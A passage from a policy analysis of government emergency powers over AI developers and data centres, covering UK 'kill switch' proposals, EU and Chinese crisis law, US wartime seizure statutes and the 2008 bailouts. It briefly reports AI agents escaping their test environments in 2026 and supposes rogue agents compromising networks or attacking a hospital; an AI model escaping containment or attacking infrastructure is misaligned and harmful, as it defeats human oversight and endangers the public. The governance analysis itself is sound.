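The amendment defined an emergency narrowly. Under UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre had caused, or contributed to, a compromise of important networks. Like the American AI Kill Switch Act, the amendment would not cover war, financial collapse or mass job loss.

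Eleven MPs supported the amendment. The Commons completed the bill's remaining stages on 16 June without adding the power. MPs also voted 255 to 77 against requiring a national strategy on dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

After AI agents escaped from tests that summer, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He called it a "vital safety net", ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or others developed it abroad, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*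 (2026).

That is a good objection to a British order against a model running in Virginia, but it is much weaker if a system in a British data centre is attacking a British hospital, because turning off the data centre could stop the attack. Andrea Miotti, whose campaign group ControlAI backed Sobel's amendment, gave malicious use of British data centres as one reason for the power.

In early September, ministers were exploring narrower powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 19 October the government proposed an AI amendment to the cyber bill, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). In February a minister had resisted singling out AI because the bill was "technology-agnostic"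 (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*).

Commentators disagree about how much the government's clause does. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that officials could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Miller, whose company HelmGuard monitors AI agents, complains in *Cyber security* that the clause does too little, describing it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. MPs have since debated the bill with the clause in it. On either reading, the clause is about finding out what happened and does not create the general shutdown power that Sobel wanted.

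Clause 43 of the bill also lets ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. A minister might try to use one to make a data centre disconnect a compromised system. The government would normally put copies of directions before Parliament, but it told MPs that it might use other forms of scrutiny where national security required secrecy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Parliament would find a secret order to shut down an AI model especially hard to check.

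Sobel also introduced a separate bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace or circumvent the authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* considered the bill unlikely to get much further without government support.

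### The European Union

The EU's newest emergency law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, has applied since 29 May 2026. Outside a crisis, it requires planning, training and exercises. If a crisis threatens to seriously disrupt the single market, the Council, made up of member states' ministers, can activate a "vigilance mode", in which officials monitor supplies of critical goods and services. If the disruption becomes severe and widespread, the Council can activate an "emergency mode" for up to six months, and can extend it.

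In emergency mode, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask companies for information and ask them to prioritize orders for crisis-related goods or services. Companies can decline these orders, so the power is much weaker than the American priority order, but a company that accepts one must carry it out.

The act also excludes semiconductors, which fall under the European Chips Act of 2023. That law has its own crisis stage, in which the Commission can require certain chip factories to prioritize particular orders. But Europe manufactures few of the advanced chips that frontier developers use, so the power would do little to secure compute for a European AI project.

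Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the closest thing the EU has to a general emergency power. It lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when supplies of certain products run short. The Commission must propose the measures, and the European Parliament has no vote. In 2022 the Council used Article 122 to cap the revenues of many electricity producers and impose a levy on the surplus profits of fossil fuel companies. On that precedent, it could plausibly ration data centre capacity in a severe compute shortage. Article 122 would be less suited to an order to stop training a dangerous model, because the danger would not be economic.

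The Commission's most direct power over AI is an ordinary regulatory one, which it can use without anyone declaring a crisis. Under the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could not use it to halt a training run. It also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

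National governments hold many of Europe's harsher emergency powers, because national security remains their responsibility. For example, a 2023 French law lets the government requisition people, goods and services when there is a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation. The AI developer Mistral is based in Paris, so the French government could give it orders more directly than the EU could under its emergency act.

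### China

China's Emergency Response Law, which the national legislature revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. It divides the government's work into four phases:

- prevention and preparation
- monitoring and early warning
- response and rescue
- recovery and reconstruction

Officials' powers are strongest in the response phase. They can requisition property, though they must return it afterwards and compensate the owner for losses. In a public security incident, they can take control of buildings, equipment and electricity supplies in a designated area. An official who classed a runaway AI agent as such an incident could therefore cut the power to the data centre running it.

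China's government has begun to prepare specifically for AI emergencies. Its 2025 national emergency plan mentions AI safety, and TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, has drafted an emergency framework for generative AI services. The framework grades incidents by severity and sets out how providers should prepare for, detect, respond to and learn from them. It is guidance, so it gives officials no new legal powers. But companies have good reason to follow it, because the internet regulator that can punish them also oversees the committee's work.

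In a war, China's government could use the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010. The legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. If the threat is direct and immediate, the cabinet and the military leadership can act before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. They can requisition civilian equipment and facilities, and impose controls on industries including finance, telecommunications and information networks. Those powers would cover most of what a government needs to put AI to military use, including data centres and the networks that connect them.

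### Speed, qualifying crises and checks

China can probably act fastest. In January 2020, officials closed off Wuhan about eight hours after announcing the plan in the middle of the night. The government can also act against a company when there is no emergency. In November 2020, the financial company Ant Group's record share sale was suspended two days before trading was due to start because regulators had intervened.

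A British minister could also act within hours, but Parliament would have to approve the regulations within days of the minister presenting them. The EU is slower because 27 governments have to negotiate. In 2022 the Council took about three weeks to adopt the Commission's emergency proposal on energy prices, which was quick by EU standards but would be long enough for a rogue AI agent to do a great deal of damage.

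Financial and labour crises fit these laws less well than wars do. The EU's emergency act excludes financial services and requires a sudden event, which rules out most gradual job losses. Article 122 is more flexible. In 2020 the Council used it to lend member states up to €100 billion to support jobs during the pandemic. That precedent would help a government pay displaced workers, but it gives little indication of whether the EU could stop companies from replacing them. China's law does not list unemployment either, but officials could treat mass protests by unemployed workers as a public security incident. The law also lets the cabinet take protective and controlling measures when an emergency seriously disrupts the national economy.

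Of the three, Britain has the strongest checks on its emergency powers. Parliament votes on emergency regulations, and courts can strike them down if they go beyond the act or violate human rights. EU courts can annul measures adopted under Article 122, but usually long after they take effect. In 2025 the European Parliament sued the Council for using the article to create a €150 billion defence loan scheme without its consent. Chinese governments must report their emergency decisions to the standing committees of the legislatures at their own level, but the Communist Party controls those bodies and the courts. A developer in China also cannot bring an ordinary administrative lawsuit against an act of state in defence or foreign affairs.

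### Models trained and hosted abroad

A government can usually control what people and companies do on its own territory. If a model is trained and hosted in Texas, Britain could ban British companies from using it and order internet providers to block it, but it could not make anyone in Texas switch it off. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Its headquarters are in London, so British regulations could bind its staff there even if the chips they used were in another country.

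The government's clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might let Britain regulate foreign AI developers. Smith argues that if an energy company used a foreign model, officials could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier and regulate it. Officials would still need a way to punish a developer that refused to cooperate, such as fining its British subsidiary, and a company with no staff or assets in Britain might ignore them.

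The EU has more leverage because its market is larger. The AI Act applies to any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. A large American developer with European customers would find it hard to ignore a fine based on its worldwide turnover. But it could comply with an order to withdraw a model by leaving the European market, and keep training and selling the model elsewhere.

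Withdrawal also hurts the country that demands it. According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction. In a cyber emergency, losing access to the best foreign models could leave defenders worse off, because the models that help attackers find software flaws also help defenders find and repair them.

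China can block foreign services more thoroughly because it already filters its internet. Its 2023 rules on generative AI let the internet regulator ask other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese law. Since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, an emergency order against them would change little. Beijing has far more power over its own developers, but many of them publish their models' weights. A Chinese order to delete a model would not bind people abroad who had already downloaded it, and a British or European order would not bind anyone running it in a third country.

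Governments that depend on foreign models can also lose access to them against their will. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that overreliance on foreign technology already gives other countries an effective kill switch over British infrastructure. He has a commercial interest in saying this because Civo competes with American cloud companies, but the dependence is real. If the US government ordered American developers to serve its armed forces first, British and European customers might have to wait, and neither the UK nor the EU could overrule the order.

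## How would a major war change the powers and the politics?

Congress wrote the government's most drastic powers over American companies with war in mind. Two laws let the president seize a plant whose owner refuses a military order, a power the Defense Production Act (DPA) has not included since the 1950s. Another law lets the president close or take over communications networks. The legislators were thinking of steel, ammunition and telephone lines, so an AI company would have many grounds to challenge the use of these laws against it.

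### The wartime powers and their triggers

The communications power is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears under the heading "War powers of President" in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. The Code also contains two seizure powers. One, in *Industrial mobilization*, applies during a war or just before one. The other, in *Utilization of industry*, is a clause of the Selective Service Act, the conscription law, and does not require a war.

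| Power | Trigger | What the president may do | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 706, priority | The United States is engaged in a war | Make carriers put essential communications first | None stated |
| Section 706, radio | He proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency | Close radio stations, or let a department run them | Just compensation for use or control |
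| Section 706, wire | He proclaims "a state or threat of war" involving the United States | Close wire facilities and remove equipment, or let a department run them | Just compensation for use or control |
| Industrial mobilisation | "In time of war or when war is imminent" | Order necessary products, and seize the plant if the owner refuses | Fair payment for goods, fair rental for the plant |
| Selective Service Act | He decides that national security requires prompt delivery of goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces | Order the goods, and seize the facility if the owner refuses or fails | Fair payment for goods, fair rental for the facility |

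The words "imminent" and "threat" let a president act before any fighting starts. They also make it harder for a company to argue that the president can use these powers only in a declared war. Congress has not declared war since 1942, and in 1970 the highest military appeals court held that "time of war" in another statute meant a declared war. But nobody declares a threat of war, so a court could hardly require a declaration first.

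Neither seizure law has an expiry date, so if the DPA lapsed on 11 December, a president facing a war could still order products from industry and require companies to fill those orders first. Executives who disobeyed would risk up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

President Franklin Roosevelt used section 706 three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when he issued an order on the control of radio stations and priority for communications. Congress added the power over wires the following month. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) nevertheless describes the section as "rarely (if ever) invoked". The Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications* describes the work of Conaty, a scholar who wants Congress to define "war" and "national emergency" and set strict time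 limits.

### Do data centres and AI models fit the wording?

A war would meet the condition for using the Communications Act's emergency powers, but it would not change the act's definition of wire communication. The act defines it as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by cable, including the facilities and services incidental to the sending. A chatbot sends text over cables, so a president might claim that the data centre behind it is a facility for wire communication. The developer would answer that the data centre exists to compute and that sending text is incidental to that. Ball and Frazier thought courts would probably reject a reading of the act that let the government vet AI models.

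The president could avoid this dispute by closing the data centre's external cables. That would cut off users and isolate any agent running inside, though a training run could continue if its data were already on site. The government might also not have to pay compensation, because section 706 provides it for "use or control" but does not mention it for closure.

The two seizure laws cover "products", "articles" and "materials" but don't mention services, which the Defense Production Act names expressly. Running a model for the Pentagon is a service, so government lawyers would probably ask instead for a copy of the model's weights on a government server, which is closer to a product. They would then have to show that a data centre is a plant equipped to manufacture "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The developer would argue that this phrase suggests physical goods because it follows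 "arms or ammunition".

Seizure would also be legally difficult where developers rent their compute from cloud providers, as many do. The president can seize a plant only after the company that owns or operates it has refused an order. If OpenAI refused an order but Microsoft had not, it is hard to see how the president could lawfully take a Microsoft data centre.

The mobilisation law is stronger than the DPA in one respect, because it covers products that a company is merely "capable of" producing. Anthropic's objection that a retrained Claude would be a new product would therefore be much weaker during a war.

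The Selective Service clause covers any "plant, mine, or other facility", which describes a data centre better than "plant" alone. But for any order above $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of a congressional session. Frontier AI contracts easily pass that threshold. The Pentagon's awards to four developers in 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Courts have held presidents to such conditions. When President Truman defended his seizure of the steel mills in 1952, his lawyers admitted he had not met the terms of this clause.

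### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The largest American takeover of an industry in wartime began on 28 December 1917, nearly nine months after the United States entered the First World War. Wilson's proclamation (1917) relied on a power Congress had granted 16 months earlier, in a clause of an army funding act of August 1916 that let the president take control of "any system" of transportation in time of war. In a statement the same day, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, Wilson (1917) called the conflict "a war of resources no less than of men".

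The president put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge but left the companies' own boards, officers and workers to run the trains. McAdoo's orders overrode those of state and federal regulators. A government that wanted to direct an AI developer could copy this arrangement and avoid replacing researchers whose work it does not understand.

U.S. Congress (1918) set the payment terms in the Federal Control Act that March. Each railway would receive up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917, and the government would keep anything above that. Congress provided $500 million for expenses. A company that disputed its payment could go to a panel of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. The government also had to return the property in substantially as good repair as when it took over.

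This formula would suit AI companies badly. A developer that has spent more than it earned for three years has no average income to guarantee, and its owners would argue that its value lies in future earnings. The 1918 act let the president negotiate a different sum when a railway's recent earnings were a "plainly inequitable" measure, and a similar exception would probably apply to most frontier developers.

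Congress tried to make the takeover temporary by calling the act emergency legislation and requiring control to end within 21 months of the exchange of ratified peace treaties. But the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21 months never began. Congress had to pass another law, which returned the railways on 1 March 1920, almost 16 months after the fighting stopped. During the takeover, the government had more than 100,000 railway cars built to standard designs, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*.

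### The plant seizures of the Second World War

During the Second World War, the government seized companies in labour disputes more than four dozen times (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020, *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*). A 1940 law let the president seize plants that refused military orders. In June 1943, after a coal strike, Congress extended the power to any plant, mine or facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war, if a labour dispute had interrupted its work.

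The seizure of Montgomery Ward, a shop and mail-order business with about 600 stores, tested how broadly those words applied. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey the National War Labor Board's orders about a union in Chicago. On 25 April 1944 Roosevelt ordered his commerce secretary to take over the Chicago operations. Two days later soldiers carried Avery out of his office, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of it. In a Gallup poll, about 60 per cent of Americans said the seizure was a mistake. The government returned the business on 9 May.

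That December, after the election, a strike in Detroit led to a second seizure, in nine cities. In *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties*, Roosevelt (1944) justified it by pointing to the great battles then being fought in Europe and the Pacific. This time the government held the properties for almost ten months, until 11:59 p.m. on 18 October 1945.

Montgomery Ward argued that selling goods is not producing them. A district judge agreed, but the Seventh Circuit appeals court reversed him by two votes to one in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945). The majority borrowed a broad definition of "production" from a peacetime labour law and said that courts should read war legislation liberally. By the majority's reasoning, children who gathered waste paper were engaged in production, so training an AI model would surely count too.

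The Supreme Court later vacated the ruling as moot because the properties had been returned, so no court has to follow it today. Judges now tend to read statutes more closely, as they did when they rejected Trump's emergency tariffs. But the case shows that a statute's narrow wording may not protect a developer in a large war.

The judges also cited Montgomery Ward's 35,466 applications for scarce goods as evidence against it, because the company had told the government that it needed the goods for the war effort. AI developers give government lawyers the same kind of evidence when they describe their data centres as vital to national security to get electricity or permits.

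Owners could recover little. The government held the Pewee Coal company's mine from 1 May to 12 October 1943, and the mine lost $36,128.96. The courts agreed that this was a taking of property, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $2,241.26, about 6 per cent of the loss.

Seizure was also a last resort. The War Labor Board and its branches handled about 362,000 cases between January 1942 and October 1944 and sent only 31 to the president. Most employers obeyed, presumably in part because they knew that refusing could lead to seizure.

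### A war over Taiwan

If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States sent its navy, the president could reasonably declare that war was imminent even before either side fired. The president could then use the mobilisation law and, with a proclamation, the power over wire communications.

The first effect would be a shortage of chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, and the US government could not use its legal powers to replace chips that factories in Taiwan stopped shipping. Under existing law, the president could put military orders first at TSMC's plant in Arizona and stop exports of chips already in the United States. The chips in American data centres would keep working, but developers could no longer count on replacing or adding to them.

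The government would probably ration compute next. With Taiwan's factories cut off, the president could easily justify the findings of scarcity and defence need that the DPA requires, at least for chips he meant to use. A developer could lose the compute for its next model without any official objecting to the model itself. The rationing power is vulnerable because the DPA has an expiry date, and the permanent seizure laws let the president order goods for the government but not divide what is left among civilians.

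Giving the military priority has the firmest legal basis. Under the Defense Production Act, the armed forces could claim first use of a developer's models and the cloud services that run them, ahead of commercial and foreign customers. If fighting began, section 706 of the Communications Act would also let the president put military traffic first on the networks between bases and data centres.

Officials would then worry about the theft of model weights. Existing law lets the government provide some protection by making security a condition of its contracts and by controlling exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to send the most advanced closed weights abroad. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but a wartime president could quickly issue a similar one. No law clearly lets the president move a company's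 weights to a guarded government site. The seizure laws let him occupy and operate a plant, which is different from taking its secrets elsewhere.

Limits on who can work on AI would meet stronger resistance. The president could bar some foreign nationals from sensitive work, because export rules treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export even inside the United States. If Congress declared war on China, the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 would let the president detain or remove Chinese citizens, including researchers whom a wartime AI project might badly need. A blockade of Taiwan alone would not trigger that act, which requires a declared war or an actual, attempted or threatened invasion of American territory.

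The president could not order engineers to stay in their jobs. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and the government's authority to draft people into the armed forces lapsed in 1973. Roosevelt asked Congress for a law to direct civilian workers, but Congress did not pass one even during the Second World War.

A ban on publishing research has the weakest legal support. The government can write secrecy into its contracts and impose secrecy orders on patent applications. But in 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of that war. A judge might block publication of a specific method for disabling air defences, but a ban on all papers about training large models would be much harder to defend. Officials would probably first ask researchers to withhold papers voluntarily. American physicists agreed to hold back papers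 on nuclear fission in 1940.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, without a declaration of war from Congress. If war alone led to government control of AI, some sign of it should have appeared in the following months.

Amazon said that Iranian drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates in the first days of the war, and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. American commanders reportedly used Anthropic's Claude during the opening attacks, although Trump had told federal agencies the day before to stop using the company's products.

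The Pentagon then did almost the opposite of what a mobilisation theory predicts. It had threatened to compel Anthropic under the DPA, and once the war began it could also plausibly invoke the mobilisation law, since this was a "time of war" in the ordinary sense. But on 3 March, less than a week into the fighting, Defense Secretary Hegseth shut the company out. He evidently thought the armed forces could manage with other suppliers.

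Officials did use emergency economic powers, but for older industries. In June Trump used the DPA to bring munitions makers together. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 26 October, describes another presidential determination, which declares petroleum production, refining and logistics essential to national defence, waives some of the act's requirements and lets the Secretary of War make purchases and give financial support. Companies are free to turn down this funding. The summary does not link the determination to Iran, though a government at war in the Gulf had an obvious reason to worry about oil.

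There is no public sign that Trump rationed compute, invoked section 706 against an AI company or seized a data centre. The year's proposals to restrain AI were prompted by agents escaping their test environments, not by the war.

The record shows that war does not always bring government control of AI, but it is much weaker evidence about a war over Taiwan. Iran had no frontier AI developers for the United States to race against, and the fighting did not cut the United States off from the factories that make its chips. Several companies were willing to sell to the Pentagon, so it had little reason to force one that was not. A long war with China could change all three.

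### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of this kind in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence. He thought a start-up could not protect superintelligence from foreign spies, and that no government would leave such a weapon in private hands once it understood how powerful the technology would be.

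He thought that the leading developers and cloud companies might join a project more or less voluntarily, rather than being taken over by force, and work with the state as defence contractors do, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site. In this argument, officials act because they are alarmed at what AI can do. That could happen without a war, but a confrontation over Taiwan would alarm them sooner.

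Part of the forecast already looks right, though its deadline has not passed. The national security agencies are far more involved in frontier AI than they were in 2024, as the Pentagon's demands on developers show.

As of early December 2026, no government project has merged the leading AI developers, which still compete with one another and have their own compute and staff. The government has also spent the year in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to bring the best researchers together.

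Aschenbrenner could reply that governments act late and then all at once, as they did over COVID-19 in early 2020. That is a fair point, but it makes his forecast hard to test before 2028, because a year with little government action would fit the delay he predicted. The evidence so far is at least as consistent with a looser outcome, in which the state is a demanding customer that bargains with several companies and punishes one.

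### Why war favours mobilising control, and when it might not

Most wartime law exists to get more out of industry. The seizure statutes let the president take over and run a plant if its owner refuses to supply the government, but they give him no power to seize one on the grounds that its product is dangerous. Political pressure would also favour production. Generals want better intelligence analysis and cyber defences immediately, while the harm from rushing a model into use may come later or never. A president who paused American training would also have to explain how he would defend the pause if China won a battle with its next model.

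War can still lead a government to shut down an industry, as it did with the gold mines in 1942. Officials might similarly halt commercial AI training to free chips and electricity for military use. But that would restrain some companies to aid mobilisation, and the armed forces might immediately train models on the same chips.

The better case for restraint starts with the possibility that AI could help cause the war. Patell and Guest argue that if foreign governments come to believe that powerful American AI threatens their survival, they may be tempted to attack before the United States has it. They could believe this mistakenly, and even without a US government project to build it. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as an extension of American state power. Scholars disagree sharply about how likely such a preventive war is,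 and Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give any country a decisive advantage.

They propose that the United States demonstrate "restraint", meaning that it should convince rivals it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. This is hard to do with promises, because a country with such a system might gain enormously from breaking one, and a later president might have different intentions from the one who made it.

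Halting the training run would avoid both problems, because a future president could not misuse a system that was never built. Patell and Guest do not include this option in their proposal, but their argument makes it look more attractive. If Chinese leaders were preparing to strike because of a particular model, stopping work on it might protect Americans better than finishing it.

A president would need good evidence that the model was the reason for the attack, and that stopping work on it would not simply reward the threat. The president would also need to know that China had stopped its own work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any government AI project develop ways to verify international limits, including controls built into chips, and prepare for threats of military action. The verification tools would take years to develop, and countries are least willing to admit inspectors from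 a country they are at war with.

A mutual halt is therefore more likely as part of a ceasefire than at the start of a war. Under American law, the power to close wire facilities ends at most six months after the war or the threat of war does, so Congress would have to pass a new law to keep the halt in place.

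## How would a financial collapse give governments a hold over AI companies?

A company about to run out of cash may accept conditions that no official could lawfully impose on it. If an American AI developer needed $10 billion within days and nobody else would lend it the money, the Treasury could offer a loan on the condition that the company halt training, which a president would struggle to order outright.

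The government's hold over an AI company depends on whether the company can raise money elsewhere. A developer that can get it from a cloud provider or a Gulf investment fund can turn the Treasury down. In a crash, private lenders cut back on lending at the same time, and the government may be the only lender left with enough money.

Governments have some of this leverage outside a crisis too. In August 2025 Intel gave the US government about a tenth of its shares in return for $8.9 billion that the government had earlier promised it as grants. But the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Depending on the terms of the deal, a large shareholding can come with very little control.

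### The rescues of 2008

Congress had prepared for the rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two shareholder-owned companies, which Congress had created, owned or guaranteed about half of American home loans. The Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 30 July 2008 set up a new regulator and let it place either company in conservatorship. On 6 September the regulator placed both companies in conservatorship, with their boards' consent, and took over the powers of their directors and shareholders. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. In return it got preferred shares paying a 10 per cent dividend, and warrants that gave it the right to buy 79.9 per cent of each company for almost nothing.

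The United States had no law designed for the failure of AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt. On 16 September, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve used section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which then let it lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances". It offered AIG up to $85 billion, secured on the company's assets, at an interest rate above 11 per cent. AIG also had to hand over a 79.9 per cent stake and replace its chief executive. The directors had a few hours to decide and accepted that evening.

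The third rescue needed a new law, the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act. The Treasury's three-page first draft would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress removed that clause and added oversight. The House voted the bill down on 29 September, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October. The act let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on "troubled assets", which could include any financial instrument the secretary thought he needed to buy to keep markets stable.

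The Treasury soon used the money to buy shares in banks. On 13 October Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked the heads of nine large banks to take a combined $125 billion. According to his talking points, if a bank did not like the offer, its regulator would make it take the capital anyway. Regulators cannot threaten an AI developer in this way, so a developer would be freer to refuse than those banks were.

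The carmakers are a closer precedent for AI companies because they were not financial companies. The Senate blocked a rescue bill for them on 11 December 2008. Eight days later President Bush lent General Motors and Chrysler $17.4 billion from the bank rescue fund, on the theory that a car company could count as a "financial institution". The loan terms limited executives' pay and let the government block large transactions. In March 2009 the Obama administration made General Motors' chief executive resign. No statute gave the president power to dismiss the head of a carmaker, but he could force the resignation because the company needed another government loan. After General Motors went through bankruptcy that summer, the Treasury owned about 61 per cent of it.

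### How the lawsuits came out

Starr International, AIG's largest shareholder before the crisis, sued over the government's 79.9 per cent stake. In 2015 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve could lend to AIG but had no power to take its shares in return. He awarded Starr nothing, however, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the finding of illegality, ruling that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. AIG's board had already decided not to sue, so the courts never settled whether the stake was lawful.

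In 2012 the Treasury replaced its 10 per cent dividend from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with a right to nearly all of their profits, and shareholders sued. The 2008 act stops courts from restraining the conservator's use of its powers, and the Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) that the new deal fell within those powers. The Court read the act as allowing the conservator to serve the public even when that is not best for the company. It agreed with the shareholders that the president must be free to dismiss the regulator's director, but a federal appeals court later found they had not shown that the limit on dismissal had harmed them.

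Another group of shareholders did better in 2023, when a jury in Washington awarded them about $612 million for breach of their rights under the companies' share contracts. That is small compared with the roughly $300 billion the two companies had paid the Treasury by 2019.

An AI developer's shareholders could expect similar treatment. Once the board had signed a rescue agreement, shareholders would have to show that they would have been better off without the money, which is very hard if the company was days from bankruptcy. A developer that wanted to contest the terms would need to do so before signing.

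### What would govern a failing AI company

None of the three powers the government used in 2008 would work for an AI company today. The conservatorship law covers only housing finance companies. The Treasury's power to make new purchases under the rescue act ended in October 2010. Congress amended section 13(3) that year so that the Federal Reserve can no longer lend to save a single company.

Special rules apply when a bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can close a bank on a Friday, sell it over the weekend and give customers access to their insured deposits on Monday. Since 2010 the FDIC has also been able to wind up other large financial companies, but only those that earn at least 85 per cent of their revenue from financial activities. This excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which earn most of their revenue from selling AI services or chips.

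Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC in 2008, told CNBC that Nvidia is not "too big to fail in a bank sense at all", according to Business Today. Depositors can empty a bank in a day, she reasoned, while Nvidia makes products that keep their commercial value and has a lot of equity to absorb losses. She still thought its collapse would be "a pretty seismic event" and that regulators should watch how much banks have lent to it and other AI companies. Her reasoning applies less well to a frontier developer, whose main assets are a model that rivals may soon surpass and researchers who can leave.

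An AI company that failed would go through ordinary bankruptcy. If it hoped to survive, it would probably file under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which normally leaves the managers in charge and stops creditors from seizing assets. The company could then borrow new money that ranks ahead of old debts, sell parts of itself with a judge's approval, and reject contracts it could no longer afford. Rejecting contracts could spread the losses to other companies. Suppose a developer had promised to buy $100 billion of computing and then rejected the contract. The data-centre owner, which might have borrowed against the contract, would have a claim for damages that might recover only a fraction of the money.

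A bankruptcy judge's main concern would be to get creditors their money, and the model weights would be one of the assets for sale. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the judge appointed an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect customers' privacy, a safeguard the US bankruptcy code includes for personal data. The code provides for no similar review before the sale of a model that can break into power grids. The US government can block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but this power would not stop a sale to an American buyer with poor security.

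The government can also approve such a sale. In 2013 it let the Chinese company Wanxiang buy A123 Systems, a bankrupt battery maker that had received federal grants. A separate American buyer took A123's defence business.

Lenders would have more influence over a failing data-centre owner than over a failing AI developer, because buildings and chips are easier to repossess than a research team. They would usually want to keep the chips running, since idle chips lose value without earning anything. A government that wanted compute could bid for it without using emergency powers.

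Other governments face the same gap but might fill it faster. In April 2025 the British Parliament passed a law in one Saturday letting ministers direct steel companies, after British Steel's Chinese owner prepared to close the company's blast furnaces. Parliament could pass a similar law for a data centre that hospitals relied on. EU governments would normally need the European Commission's approval before subsidising a failing company.

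### Which public money is available

The Federal Reserve can still lend in a crisis through programmes that are open to a broad group of borrowers, with at least five companies eligible. The Treasury secretary must approve the programme, borrowers must be solvent, and their collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers. In 2020 the Federal Reserve used this power to buy corporate bonds, including Apple's. A similar programme could support Alphabet or Microsoft, whose bonds are highly rated, but a loss-making developer might not qualify.

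These programmes would also give officials little control. When the Federal Reserve bought Apple's bonds from investors, Apple did not have to sign anything. So the lending that is legally easiest today comes with the fewest conditions, and the kind that gave the government control of AIG is no longer allowed.

The president could also use the funding powers of the Defense Production Act (DPA). In July 2025 the Pentagon used them to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a mining company, and became its largest shareholder. The same method could give the government a stake in a developer that served the armed forces. But the president can spend only what Congress provides, and this option will no longer be available if the act lapses on 11 December.

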